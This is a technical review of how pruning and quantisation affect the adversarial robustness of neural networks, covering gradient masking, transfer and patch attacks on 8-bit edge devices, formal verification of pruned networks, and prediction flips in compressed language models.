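Sehwag and colleagues checked for gradient masking with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one that needs no gradients. Robust accuracy fell to 48.3% for the unpruned VGG-16 and 44.8% for the 95%-pruned version. Both drops were a little under four points, so pruning does not seem to have made the network look more robust than it is. Quantising the pruned networks to 8 bits lowered accuracy by less than another half point, even at 99% sparsity.

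The results are less favourable on ImageNet, a harder task. At half the radius, an unpruned ResNet-50 scored 60.2% on clean images and 32.0% under attack. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA scored 31.5% and 13.0%, compared with 24.8% and 9.8% for magnitude pruning. HYDRA's search still helped, but the network lost about three-fifths of its robust accuracy. When Sehwag and colleagues pruned whole filters, removing half of those in VGG-16, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and 34.7% with magnitude pruning.

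### The dispute over pruning without a robust objective

Most pruned networks have had no adversarial training, and the literature disagrees on whether pruning makes such networks easier or harder to attack. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that moderate sparsity increased robustness and extreme sparsity reduced it. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) found that removing filters or whole layers increased robustness.

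In contrast, Wang and colleagues found in a 2018 manuscript that pruned networks were easier to attack than the originals. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the manuscript went unpublished because its experimental evidence was too weak. They also count *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) among the negative findings because it concluded that naive compression may reduce robustness. To address this, Gui and colleagues ran adversarial training under a fixed size limit. They wrote each layer's weight matrix as UV + C, capped the total number of non-zero entries in the three matrices, and allowed the non-zero entries of each matrix only 2ᵇ distinct values. This combines pruning, factorisation and quantisation in one problem.

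Guo and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the gains. If the margin at some input is m and shrinks by at most K per unit of distance, the answer cannot change within a distance of m/K. They prove an upper bound on the expected value of K that falls as the network becomes sparser. However, the theorem does not cover the margin, and if pruning halves both m and K, the safe distance stays the same. The proof also assumes that weights are removed at random and does not cover retraining, whereas real methods choose which weights to remove and then retrain the network. The argument makes a gain plausible but does not predict one for any particular network.

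Weak attacks are the most obvious explanation for the conflicting results. Neither Jordao and Pedrini nor Guo and colleagues used PGD, which takes many steps. Jordao and Pedrini used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes only one, and attacks that blur or cover part of the image. Guo and colleagues used FGSM and a variant of it for changes limited at each pixel. They used two stronger attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, for changes limited by their overall Euclidean length, so that part of their evidence is better.

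The choice of attack cannot explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues also found their losses under FGSM. But it limits what the results mean, since a gain or loss of a few points under FGSM matters little if a better attack makes both networks misclassify nearly every image. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, neither the pruned nor the original network withstood PGD, which matches the 0% that Sehwag and colleagues recorded for an ordinary VGG-16.

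Retraining probably explains part of the difference. Both positive studies retrained their networks after pruning, and Pavlitska and colleagues found that most networks in the literature were more robust with retraining than without it. But retraining does not always make a pruned network more robust than the unpruned one. Jordao and Pedrini fine-tuned a pruned VGG16 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes, and its accuracy under FGSM was still 2.21 points lower than the unpruned network's.

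The evidence for an effect of sparsity is stronger. According to Gui and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found that robustness rose with pruning, then fell once fewer than about 5% of the weights remained. Wang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network became slightly more accurate and more robust when they removed less than half of its weights. In a Wide ResNet trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and pruned with HYDRA, robust accuracy rose from 60.1% to 62.8% at 90% sparsity and fell to 52.4% at 99%. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, by contrast, lost robustness at every pruning ratio tested. Light pruning seems most likely to be harmless, or even useful, when the network is large for its task.

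Some of the optimism about pruning comes from the choice of baseline. At 99% sparsity, the HYDRA network is 10.2 points less robust than the dense network but 17.1 points more robust than an equally sparse one trained from scratch, so pruning it is a gain only for a developer who can't use the dense network. The choice of baseline does not resolve the dispute over ordinary networks, because Guo and colleagues, Jordao and Pedrini, and Wang and colleagues all compared pruned networks with unpruned ones.

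Differences in architecture may be a simpler explanation. Jordao and Pedrini removed filters from three networks, keeping the dataset, attack and retraining the same. Accuracy under FGSM rose by 3.68 points for ResNet56 and 0.64 for MobileNetV2, but fell by 2.21 for VGG16. Two teams testing different networks could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

The choice of which weights to keep can matter more than the architecture. Sehwag and colleagues took the ordinary VGG-16, which had 0% robust accuracy, and searched for the half of its weights that minimised the robust loss. With those weights unchanged, the pruned network had 43.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a full network trained adversarially. Pruning can therefore make a vulnerable network robust, but this search used adversarial examples throughout. It amounts to adversarial training of the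 pruning mask instead of the weights, so the result is not evidence that ordinary pruning is a defence.

### The adversarial pruning benchmark

By 2024 there were at least 26 methods for pruning a network while preserving its robustness, and their published results were hard to compare. Piras and colleagues found that only 9 of the 26 papers had used AutoAttack. They took the methods with working code, trained and pruned networks at several sparsities, and ran AutoAttack on the whole test set at a radius of 8/255. The experiments covered 168 combinations of method, network, dataset and sparsity, although a few networks failed to train.

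The table gives CIFAR-10 results for five methods that prune an already trained ResNet-18, before and after they remove 99% of its weights.

| Method | Clean, unpruned | Clean, pruned | Robust, unpruned | Robust, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30% | 83.11% | 49.48% | 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 79.28% | 72.21% | 46.92% | 38.80% |
| RADMM | 79.06% | 71.17% | 44.42% | 37.21% |
| MAD | 80.27% | 58.90% | 43.50% | 29.26% |
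| PwoA | 81.30% | 76.33% | 49.48% | 28.95% |

(Piras and colleagues could not reproduce MAD's published results on CIFAR-10 and fell short by about 5 points, so its row may be too low.)

HARP extends HYDRA's kind of search by also learning how many weights to remove from each layer. It is the best method in the table, but its pruned network is 4.0 points less accurate than the original under attack, while being 1.8 points more accurate on clean images. The gap is larger for PwoA, which fine-tunes the pruned network by distillation from the robust original instead of by adversarial training. At 95% sparsity, its clean accuracy was 82.58%, 1.3 points above the original's, but its robust accuracy was 41.25%, 8.2 points below. Both pruned networks would seem better than the originals if only clean accuracy were measured.

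The original comparison between HYDRA and magnitude pruning removed the same share of weights from every layer. For the benchmark, Piras and colleagues also combined magnitude pruning with LAMP, a formula that needs little compute and sets a different share for each layer. At 99% sparsity, LAMP raised the robust accuracy of magnitude pruning from 30.04% to 36.98% on ResNet-18 and from 27.52% to 33.07% on VGG-16. HYDRA reached 38.80% and 35.56%. LAMP therefore closed 79% of the gap to HYDRA on ResNet-18 and 69% on VGG-16, without searching over individual weights. How much to remove from each layer seems to matter at least as much as which weights to remove within it.

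Published robustness figures were usually too high. Where a paper reported only a PGD result, Piras and colleagues' AutoAttack figure for the same or a similar sparsity was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower. This gap does not necessarily mean that pruning caused gradient masking, since Sehwag and colleagues' unpruned VGG-16 also lost 3.6 points when they switched from PGD to AutoAttack. Some of the gap may also come from differences in training, because Piras and colleagues had to recreate the networks.

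Even when all the pruning methods face the same attack, their ranking depends on the perturbation radius. Piras and colleagues also ran an attack that searches for the smallest successful change to each image, which gives robust accuracy at every radius. Of the three best methods, HARP was the most robust to small changes and HYDRA to large ones. FlyingBird, which prunes during training and can restore weights it has removed, was the most robust only in a narrow range around 8/255, the radius most papers report.

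### Proofs for pruned networks

These figures all come from attacks, so they are upper bounds. In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) instead counted proofs of robustness. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in NASA images of the surface of Mars, all with an ordinary loss. They then removed between 10% and 80% of the convolutional weights by magnitude and retrained each network until it again reached a fixed accuracy, 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars images. For 100 inputs per network, they gave the verifier α,β-CROWN five minutes to prove that no change within a given radius could alter the network's answer.

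The table gives the average number of proofs per network, with the standard deviation across the ten networks.

| Weights removed | MNIST, radius 0.006 | MNIST, radius 0.007 | Mars, radius 0.0003 | Mars, radius 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 77.6 ± 7.4 | 36.5 ± 12.8 |
| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
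| 70% | 65.9 ± 20.3 | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best pruning ratio is 40–50% for MNIST and 70–80% for the Mars images. Their abstract gives 70–90% for Mars, but they tested nothing above 80%. The evidence for the gains is weak. On MNIST, 40% pruning added about 3 proofs at the smaller radius, but individual networks differed by far more, and 20% pruning reduced the number of proofs. On the Mars images, the gain of 4.8 proofs from 70% pruning is more convincing, but it is the largest of many comparisons and disappears at the two largest radii.

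The radii for Mars are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, more than four times the largest radius tested. These proofs therefore concern changes too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record.

The losses on MNIST are much clearer than the gains. With 80% of the weights pruned, the number of proofs fell from 81.6 to 51.2 at the smaller radius and from 54.3 to 16.6 at the larger one, although the networks were still about 99.4% accurate.

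The number of proofs can change after pruning because the network's robustness has changed or because the network has become easier or harder to verify. A verifier with a time limit can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Suppose it proves 54 of 100 cases, finds counterexamples in 20 and runs out of time on 26. If pruning raises the proofs to 60 and lowers the timeouts to 20, the network may only have become easier to verify. If the proofs rise to 60 and the counterexamples fall to 14, the network has become more robust on at least some inputs. Le and Cao report only the number of cases solved, and they suggest that fewer connections simplify the verifier's search.

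Sparsity can simplify that search without any change in robustness. The neuron from the first section has weights 0.37, −0.52 and 0.94, so its weighted sum can move by up to 0.183 when each input moves by up to 0.1. If the sum starts at 0.16, it can range from −0.023 to 0.343. The ReLU could then either output zero or pass its input through, and the verifier may have to examine both cases. If a developer prunes the weight of 0.37 and retraining restores the sum to 0.16, the range shrinks to between 0.014 and 0.306. The ReLU then always passes its input through, so only one case remains. Each neuron settled in this way can halve the number of combinations left to check.

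Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, pruned networks to make them easier to verify. Without pruning, complete verifiers mostly failed to finish within ten minutes on networks of 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections. Removing neurons helped every verifier tested, and some combinations of settings and verifier finished every case in time. Removing individual weights helped only in small networks and at high sparsity, such as 90%. This makes sense because removing a neuron eliminates its ReLU, while removing a weight only narrows the range of the ReLU's input.

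Sehwag and colleagues also applied HYDRA to networks trained for certification, which can help separate the two effects. One group of networks relied on interval bounds, which become tighter when a neuron has fewer inputs. For the larger of two such networks, pruning 90% of the weights raised the provably robust share of CIFAR-10 test images from 45.5% to 46.1% at a radius of 2/255. Another group relied on randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among the network's predictions for many noisy copies of an image. The certificate holds with a stated high probability and depends only on the vote, so a sparser network is no easier to certify unless its predictions become more consistent. In this group, the certified share fell from 61.1% to 60.7% for VGG-16 and from 63.3% to 63.0% for a Wide ResNet after pruning. The two groups used different networks and training, and all the changes are small,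 but the pattern is what one would expect if the first group's gain came from tighter bounds and not from greater robustness.

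## Whether eight-bit networks on small devices are harder to attack

Many doorbells, parking monitors and industrial sensors run neural networks on microcontrollers, cheap low-power chips that usually compute in 8-bit integers. The best evidence suggests that an 8-bit network is about as robust as its 32-bit original. Several studies have found 8-bit networks harder to fool, but most of this advantage comes from attacks that fail on rounded arithmetic, and it nearly disappears when the adversarial examples come from the 32-bit network instead. At 4 or 5 bits, ordinary quantisation can considerably reduce robustness while accuracy hardly changes.

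### The case for greater robustness

Rounding can erase a small perturbation. If a network rounds its inputs to multiples of 0.1, then 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5, so changing one to the other has no effect on the network's output.

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on MNIST, using weights of 1 to 10 bits, and attacked them with FGSM. Networks with more bits did better against changes smaller than about 0.01 per pixel, but those with fewer bits did better against larger changes, and 1-bit weights did best.

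Their explanation is geometric. With fewer bits per weight, a network cannot divide the space of inputs as finely, so inputs should lie further from the nearest decision boundary. For q-bit weights and n inputs, they estimate the average distance as

1 / (2^(q + 0.5) × n^1.5),

which doubles with each bit removed. The estimate is a worst case, because it assumes that the network cuts up the space as finely as its weights allow. For 8-bit weights and 784 pixels it gives about 0.00000013, while a change of 0.01 in every pixel has a Euclidean length of 0.28. A formula so far from the scale of the experiment can't explain the result.

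In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested three networks built for microcontrollers, one each for classifying CIFAR-10 images, detecting people and recognising coffee plant diseases. Quantising them to 8 bits lowered their accuracy by less than one percentage point. The number format on the chip allows no exact gradients, so Costa and Pinto attacked the quantised networks only with methods that query the network and observe its outputs. The Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, reduced the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network to 6.1% accuracy but left the 8-bit one at 82.3%. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class, reduced the two networks to similar accuracies (7.7% at 32 bits and 6.5% at 8 bits), but the average Euclidean length of its changes was 0.19 for the 32-bit network and 1.38 for the 8-bit one. Costa and Pinto concluded that inputs lie further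 from the decision boundary at lower precision.

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, also rated 8-bit post-training quantisation above pruning and distillation for robustness. However, their software could not compute gradients for the quantised networks, so they did not run four of the seven attacks, including PGD, on those networks.

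### Gradient masking

PGD relies on gradients. Rounding a network's activations makes its output a step function, whose gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps.

Suppose a network rounds its input to the nearest 0.1 and outputs B if the result is above 0.58, and A otherwise. The input 0.52 rounds to 0.5, so the output is A. An attacker who tries 0.51 and 0.53 gets the same result from both and can't tell which direction to move. But 0.56 rounds to 0.6 and gives B, whereas without rounding the attacker would have to go past 0.58. Rounding therefore makes this input easier to attack, but the slope there is zero and doesn't reveal this. Rounding makes the input 0.64 harder to attack, because the attacker has to go below 0.55 instead of 0.58 to get A. The slope is zero there too, so it doesn't show which inputs rounding has protected.

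One of Costa and Pinto's attacks, ZOO, estimates the slope by slightly raising and lowering a pixel's value and comparing the scores. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network it ended up changing no pixels, so the 87.5% accuracy recorded "under attack" is the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

They also tried the adversarial examples made for the 32-bit network on the 8-bit one. The table gives the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10.

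| Attack | 32 bits, direct | 8 bits, direct | 8 bits, with examples made on the 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, limited per pixel | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square, limited in Euclidean length | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | not run | 9.8% |

For ZOO and both versions of the Square Attack, adversarial examples made for another network worked better than examples made for the target. They would normally be expected to work less well, so Costa and Pinto take this as a sign of gradient masking. They also estimated the slopes numerically and found that 70.2% were zero at 32 bits and 88.2% at 8 bits.

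The AutoAttack result also undermines their conclusion about distance. Its perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 0.17, about an eighth of what the Boundary Attack needed on the 8-bit network, yet they reduced that network's accuracy to 9.8%. Most images therefore had adversarial examples nearby that the Boundary Attack had not found. The other two networks show the same pattern at 8 bits, with accuracies of 2.2% and 9.5%.

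Costa and Pinto offer one more argument for greater distance from the decision boundary. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works, reduced the 32-bit network's accuracy to 6.6%, but the same examples left the 16-bit network with 46.1% and the 8-bit one with 78.4%. This does not establish greater distance, because an example that barely crosses one network's boundary can fall short after any slight shift of that boundary, whichever way most of it has moved. The changes also averaged only about 0.001 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than half a grey level, and rounding the image to 8 bits, as happens when it is saved in an ordinary file, would remove much of the change and protect the 32-bit network too.

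In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) documented a clearer case of masking, which produced an apparent 20-point gain in accuracy under attack. They reproduced an earlier defence that passes activations through a tanh curve and then rounds them to 2 bits. With adversarial training, the quantised network kept 71.0% accuracy under a direct PGD attack, compared with 50.5% at full precision. On adversarial examples transferred from another network, it kept only 61.6%, compared with 65.6% at full precision. When they replaced the tanh curve with a clipped ReLU, the quantised network did slightly worse than the full-precision one on both tests.

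Costa and Pinto report that Bernhard and colleagues found this problem when activations were quantised, but not when only the weights were. This makes sense because rounding only the weights leaves the output a continuous function of the input. Giacobbe and colleagues tested a quantised digit classifier that rounded its activations, and their solver found a few adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack had missed.

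### Attacks that transfer

Transfer helps expose masking, but it is also a risk. A company may put a compressed network in a cheap product and run the original on its own servers, so an attack on one could work on the other. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *To Compress or Not to Compress* with two small classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They attacked the compressed networks directly, then tried adversarial examples made on the originals against the compressed networks, and vice versa.

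Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose attacks that transfer poorly. Only 7% of DeepFool's examples transferred between two MNIST networks trained from different random starts. The attacks transferred between an original network and its quantised version about equally well at every precision above 8 bits. At 4 bits they became slightly less effective, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mostly to clipping. Their 4-bit format had a single bit for the whole-number part, so large activations were all capped at the same value, and an attacker could no longer make one much larger than the rest. Examples made on extremely sparse networks did not fool the originals, but those networks had lost too much accuracy to be worth deploying. Zhao and colleagues concluded that shipping only a compressed network adds little security.

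In those experiments, the attacker had a copy of a closely related network. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, assumed that the attacker sees only the classes the device outputs. They trained a full-precision network to imitate those outputs, used its gradients to create adversarial images, and tried these images on the 8-bit target. The imitation agreed with the target on about 83% of CIFAR-10 images. In a test on 1,000 images, changes of up to 8/255 per pixel reduced the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

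They compare this fall of 47.3 points with 19.7 points for the best earlier attack that used class scores. The comparison is loose because the earlier figure comes from Costa and Pinto's experiments, where the starting accuracy was 87.5% and a pixel could change by seven times as much. In the same experiments, attacks that used only the predicted class had already reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 6.5% and 13.0%, although they needed changes larger than 8/255 and many more queries.

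Huckelberry and colleagues also describe their attack as specific to quantised networks, but it reduced the 32-bit version's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, nearly as large a drop as in the 8-bit version. Several earlier attacks, by contrast, worked far better at 32 bits. The new result is therefore good evidence that rounding gave no protection against this attack, but poor evidence that 8-bit networks have a special weakness.

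The attack was much weaker on person detection, where accuracy fell by only 10 to 13 points. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class classifier has a simpler boundary, which takes a larger change to cross. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because AutoAttack's transferred examples left Costa and Pinto's 8-bit person detector with 2.2% accuracy. Poor imitations of the target would explain the result better, since they were only 70% to 72% accurate at this task, compared with 85.6% for the target.

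A patch attack replaces a small part of the image with a conspicuous pattern, rather than relying on small changes. An attacker could print the pattern and stick it on an object. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, made patches using 32-bit networks and tested them on lower-precision ones. One kind of patch fooled a 32-bit VGG-16 on 87.2% of CIFAR-10 images and the 2-bit version on 76.7%.

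The paper's main claim is a success rate above 70% even at 2 bits, but some of its results are lower. The success rate of another kind of patch fell from 95.7% at 32 bits to 48.9% at 2 bits, and it fell to 41.8% in a separate test of 8-bit networks. On ImageNet, patches with success rates above 96% at 32 bits succeeded 50% to 66% of the time at 2 bits. Quantisation thus weakened the patches but did not stop them. An attacker who designed the patch for the quantised network might do better.

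Guesmi and colleagues accept that low precision weakens pixel-level attacks. In one of their tests, under PGD with changes of up to 0.03, a network trained with quantisation kept 52.6% accuracy, compared with 3.2% for the 32-bit version and 8.3% for a version quantised after training. None of the three had adversarial training. They attribute the effect of quantisation to distorted gradients, which is a reason to suspect gradient masking rather than robustness.

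### Equal robustness in EEG decoders

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran a more careful comparison on networks that use EEG, electrical signals recorded from the scalp, to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. They trained two kinds of network on recordings from nine people, repeated the training with three random seeds, and used the same attack on every version. To get gradients, they simulated the rounding in software and used the straight-through estimator.

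The table gives results for one of the networks, EEGNet, under PGD with a fixed limit on the change.

| Version | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| 8 bits, quantised after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| 8 bits, quantisation-aware training | 57.45% | 22.52% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so the attack may have been too strong to reveal a difference. The attack affected the second network less, but its scores were still almost the same, at 42.39% with 32 bits and 42.08% with 8 bits.

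Rehman and Shafique then checked for masking. In a pilot, 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD gave the same average accuracy, so a longer search was unlikely to find much more. Examples made on the 32-bit EEGNet left the version quantised after training at 22.78%, almost the same as the 22.57% under direct attack. To compare the two, they divided the fall in accuracy under transferred examples by the fall under direct attack:

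(57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994.

A value well above 1 would have suggested that the direct attack was failing. Transfer in the other direction gave 0.997. The gradients at 8 and 32 bits also pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. By contrast, Costa and Pinto reported a similarity of 0.00 for CIFAR-10, even between 32 and 16 bits. AutoAttack's examples transferred well between those same networks, which is hard to reconcile with a similarity of 0.00, so that figure may be a measurement error.

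Pruning half of the weights left EEGNet's accuracy under attack at 23.60% but lowered the transfer ratios to 0.963 and 0.928. The pruned network was as easy to attack as the original, but slightly fewer adversarial examples worked on both.

These results cover two small networks, one dataset and gradient-based attacks. Rehman and Shafique checked the simulation against a real device for one seed, and the predictions matched in 95% to 98% of cases. The device was a Jetson Orin Nano, which is much more powerful than a microcontroller, and it ran some operations in 32 bits.

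Robustness from adversarial training also seems to survive 8-bit quantisation. Costa and Pinto counted a defence as successful if accuracy under attack stayed within 20 points of the undefended network's clean accuracy. Whenever a training method met this standard at 32 bits, it also met it at 16 and 8. Some methods met it at lower precision but not at 32 bits, which may again reflect masking at 8 bits.

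### How rounding can amplify a perturbation

Rounding to fewer bits can do real harm. Suppose each layer of a network doubles its input and rounds the result to the nearest 0.1.

| Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Layer 3 without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.22 → 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.13 | 0.26 → 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.04 |

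Without rounding, a change of 0.01 in the input always changes the output by 0.08. With rounding, increasing the input from 0.11 to 0.12 doesn't change the output, but increasing it from 0.12 to 0.13 changes the output by 0.4. A real network has thousands of activations, and an attacker only has to push enough of them across a rounding threshold.

Lin and colleagues describe the growth with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function f has a constant of at most k if

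‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ k ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂.

For a network of L layers, the constants multiply:

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(layer 1) × Lip(layer 2) × … × Lip(layer L).

In the example without rounding, the bound is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which gives exactly the change of 0.08. Ten layers, each with a constant of 1.5, could multiply a perturbation by almost 58.

Rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change in the input can shift the output by a whole step. But it can add at most one step, s, to the difference between two values. If a layer multiplies differences by at most k before rounding, a difference of d becomes at most kd + s. With s = 0.1 and an initial difference of 0.01, the bounds after each of three layers are 0.12, 0.34 and 0.78 for k = 2, and about 0.11, 0.15 and 0.18 for k = 0.5. Layers that don't stretch differences therefore keep the rounding errors of earlier layers from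 growing.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the first layer's activations on clean and adversarial images, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the two sets of activations closer when the attack changed each pixel by up to about 3 out of 255, and moved them further apart when the changes were larger. In a VGG-16, the relative difference also grew from layer to layer, and faster with fewer bits.

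The proposed remedy, defensive quantisation, adds a training penalty that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1. The table gives accuracy without attack, then accuracy under FGSM with pixel values changed by up to 8/255.

| | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantisation | 92.8 / 14.1 | 93.9 / 19.0 | 94.7 / 30.2 | 94.8 / 39.3 |
| Defensive quantisation | 95.6 / 51.3 | 95.8 / 49.8 | 95.8 / 51.8 | 95.9 / 49.1 |

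Ordinary quantisation to 5 bits lowered standard accuracy by 0.1 points and accuracy under attack by 9.1. Masking can't explain this loss, since it would have made the quantised network look better. The experiment tested nothing above 5 bits, but the loss shrinks as bits are added, which fits the 8-bit EEG decoders showing no clear loss.

Most of the benefit of defensive quantisation comes from the penalty, which raised accuracy under FGSM by 9.8 points before any quantisation. Rounding to 5 bits added 2.7 points. Against PGD at the same limit, a 1-bit version kept only 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for an ordinary full-precision network. Under transferred PGD examples, the 1-bit version was less accurate than the full-precision network (50% against 64%). The method was more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it raised accuracy under PGD by 6 or 7 points.

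### What a sound test must include

To test whether quantisation preserves robustness, researchers have to attack the original and quantised networks on the same images, with the same limit on how much each image can change. They should attack the quantised network using gradients computed through simulated rounding, and check that more steps and random restarts don't lower its accuracy much further. They also need to try adversarial examples made against the original network, and a gradient-free attack with steps large enough to cross a rounding threshold. None of the main studies did all of this.

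| Study | Gradients through simulated rounding | Attack without gradients | Source of transferred examples | Run on a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | No | A separately trained network | No |
| Costa and Pinto | No | Yes | The 32-bit original | Yes |
| Huckelberry and colleagues | No | No | An imitation of the target | Yes |
| Rehman and Shafique | Yes | No | The 32-bit original | For one seed |

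An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack succeeds on 400 of 1,000 images and another on 350, with 150 images in common. Together they succeed on 600, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. The stronger attack alone would give 60%.

It also helps to raise the limit on how much an attack can change the image until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with one of another class, so an attack that still fails is broken. Every result should also be reported alongside the network's accuracy without an attack. When Rehman and Shafique pruned 70% of EEGNet's weights, PGD lowered its accuracy only from 25.96% to 24.01%, because the network was already doing little better than guessing.

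Finally, the tester should run the adversarial examples on the device itself, since its rounding may differ from the simulation's. If attackers could put a patch in front of the camera, the test should include patches, because tests that limit the change to each pixel exclude them.

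## Compressed models with the same accuracy and different answers

Compression can also change a network's answers on ordinary inputs. Accuracy often doesn't reveal this, because new mistakes and new correct answers offset each other. In current language models, 4-bit quantisation often changes 3% to 8% of the answers on a test while accuracy changes by about a percentage point or less. Some answers would change even without compression, since retraining a network or restarting its server can also alter them.

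### Images that pruned classifiers label differently

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared populations of pruned and unpruned networks. For ImageNet, they trained 30 unpruned ResNet-50 classifiers and 30 more at each of several sparsities, using magnitude pruning during training. They called a test image a pruning-identified exemplar (PIE) if the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned networks. This rule ignores the correct label, so it measures disagreement rather than error.

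They also tested whether some classes lost more accuracy than others. If overall accuracy falls by 4 points and accuracy on one class also falls by 4, that class has lost no more than its share. They used a t-test at the 5% level to identify classes whose accuracy had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy | Classes flagged, of 1,000 | PIEs, of 50,000 images |
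|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The 16-bit results suggest that much of this is noise. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes a network, yet it produced 2,019 PIEs. Hooker and colleagues describe training a separate population for each compression method, so most of these disagreements probably come from different random seeds. They did not compare two unpruned populations, which would have settled this. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) confirms that separate training runs of the same architecture disagree substantially, even on images they tend to classify correctly.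 Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% significance level would also flag about 50 classes by chance, close to the 58 in the 16-bit row.

Compared with this background, pruning 30% of the weights had little visible effect. The 8-bit versions added fewer than 200 PIEs, though they affected more classes than chance would explain. Pruning 90% of the weights added about 3,100 PIEs and nearly 600 flagged classes. Some of these classes did relatively better and others relatively worse, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

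PIEs were already hard for the unpruned networks, which correctly classified 39.8% of those found at 90% sparsity, compared with 81.2% of the other images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs. The participants judged that 59% of the PIEs showed several objects, compared with 40% of the other images. They also judged that PIEs more often required a choice between very similar classes (44% against 9%) or had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%).

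Some of the disagreement may therefore be harmless. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one label to the other has not necessarily got worse. But heavier pruning also reached images that the original networks handled better: their accuracy on the PIEs was 26% at 30% sparsity and 40% at 90%. (The paper also reports that 16% of the images in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, became PIEs at 90% sparsity. This conflicts with its own accuracy figures. Errors on those images alone would amount to 8% of the test set, but the reported total error is about 6%.)

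### Flips in language models

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, brought the question to language models. They define a flip as an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Suppose a model answers ten questions before and after quantisation:

| Questions | Original | Quantised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right | No change |
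| 6 and 7 | Right | Wrong | Two flips |
| 8 and 9 | Wrong | Right | Two flips |
| 10 | Wrong (B) | Wrong (C) | A changed answer, but not a flip |

Both versions score 70%. *HiFA4* (2026) gives the change in accuracy as the number of answers gained minus the number lost, divided by the number of questions, which here is (2 − 2)/10 = 0. The flip rate adds gains and losses, so it is (2 + 2)/10 = 40%. Top-1 equivalence fails on five questions, the four that flipped and question 10.

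Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another because exact wording rarely matches in free-form tasks. They estimate that including these changes on multiple-choice tests would raise their figures by 20% to 40%.

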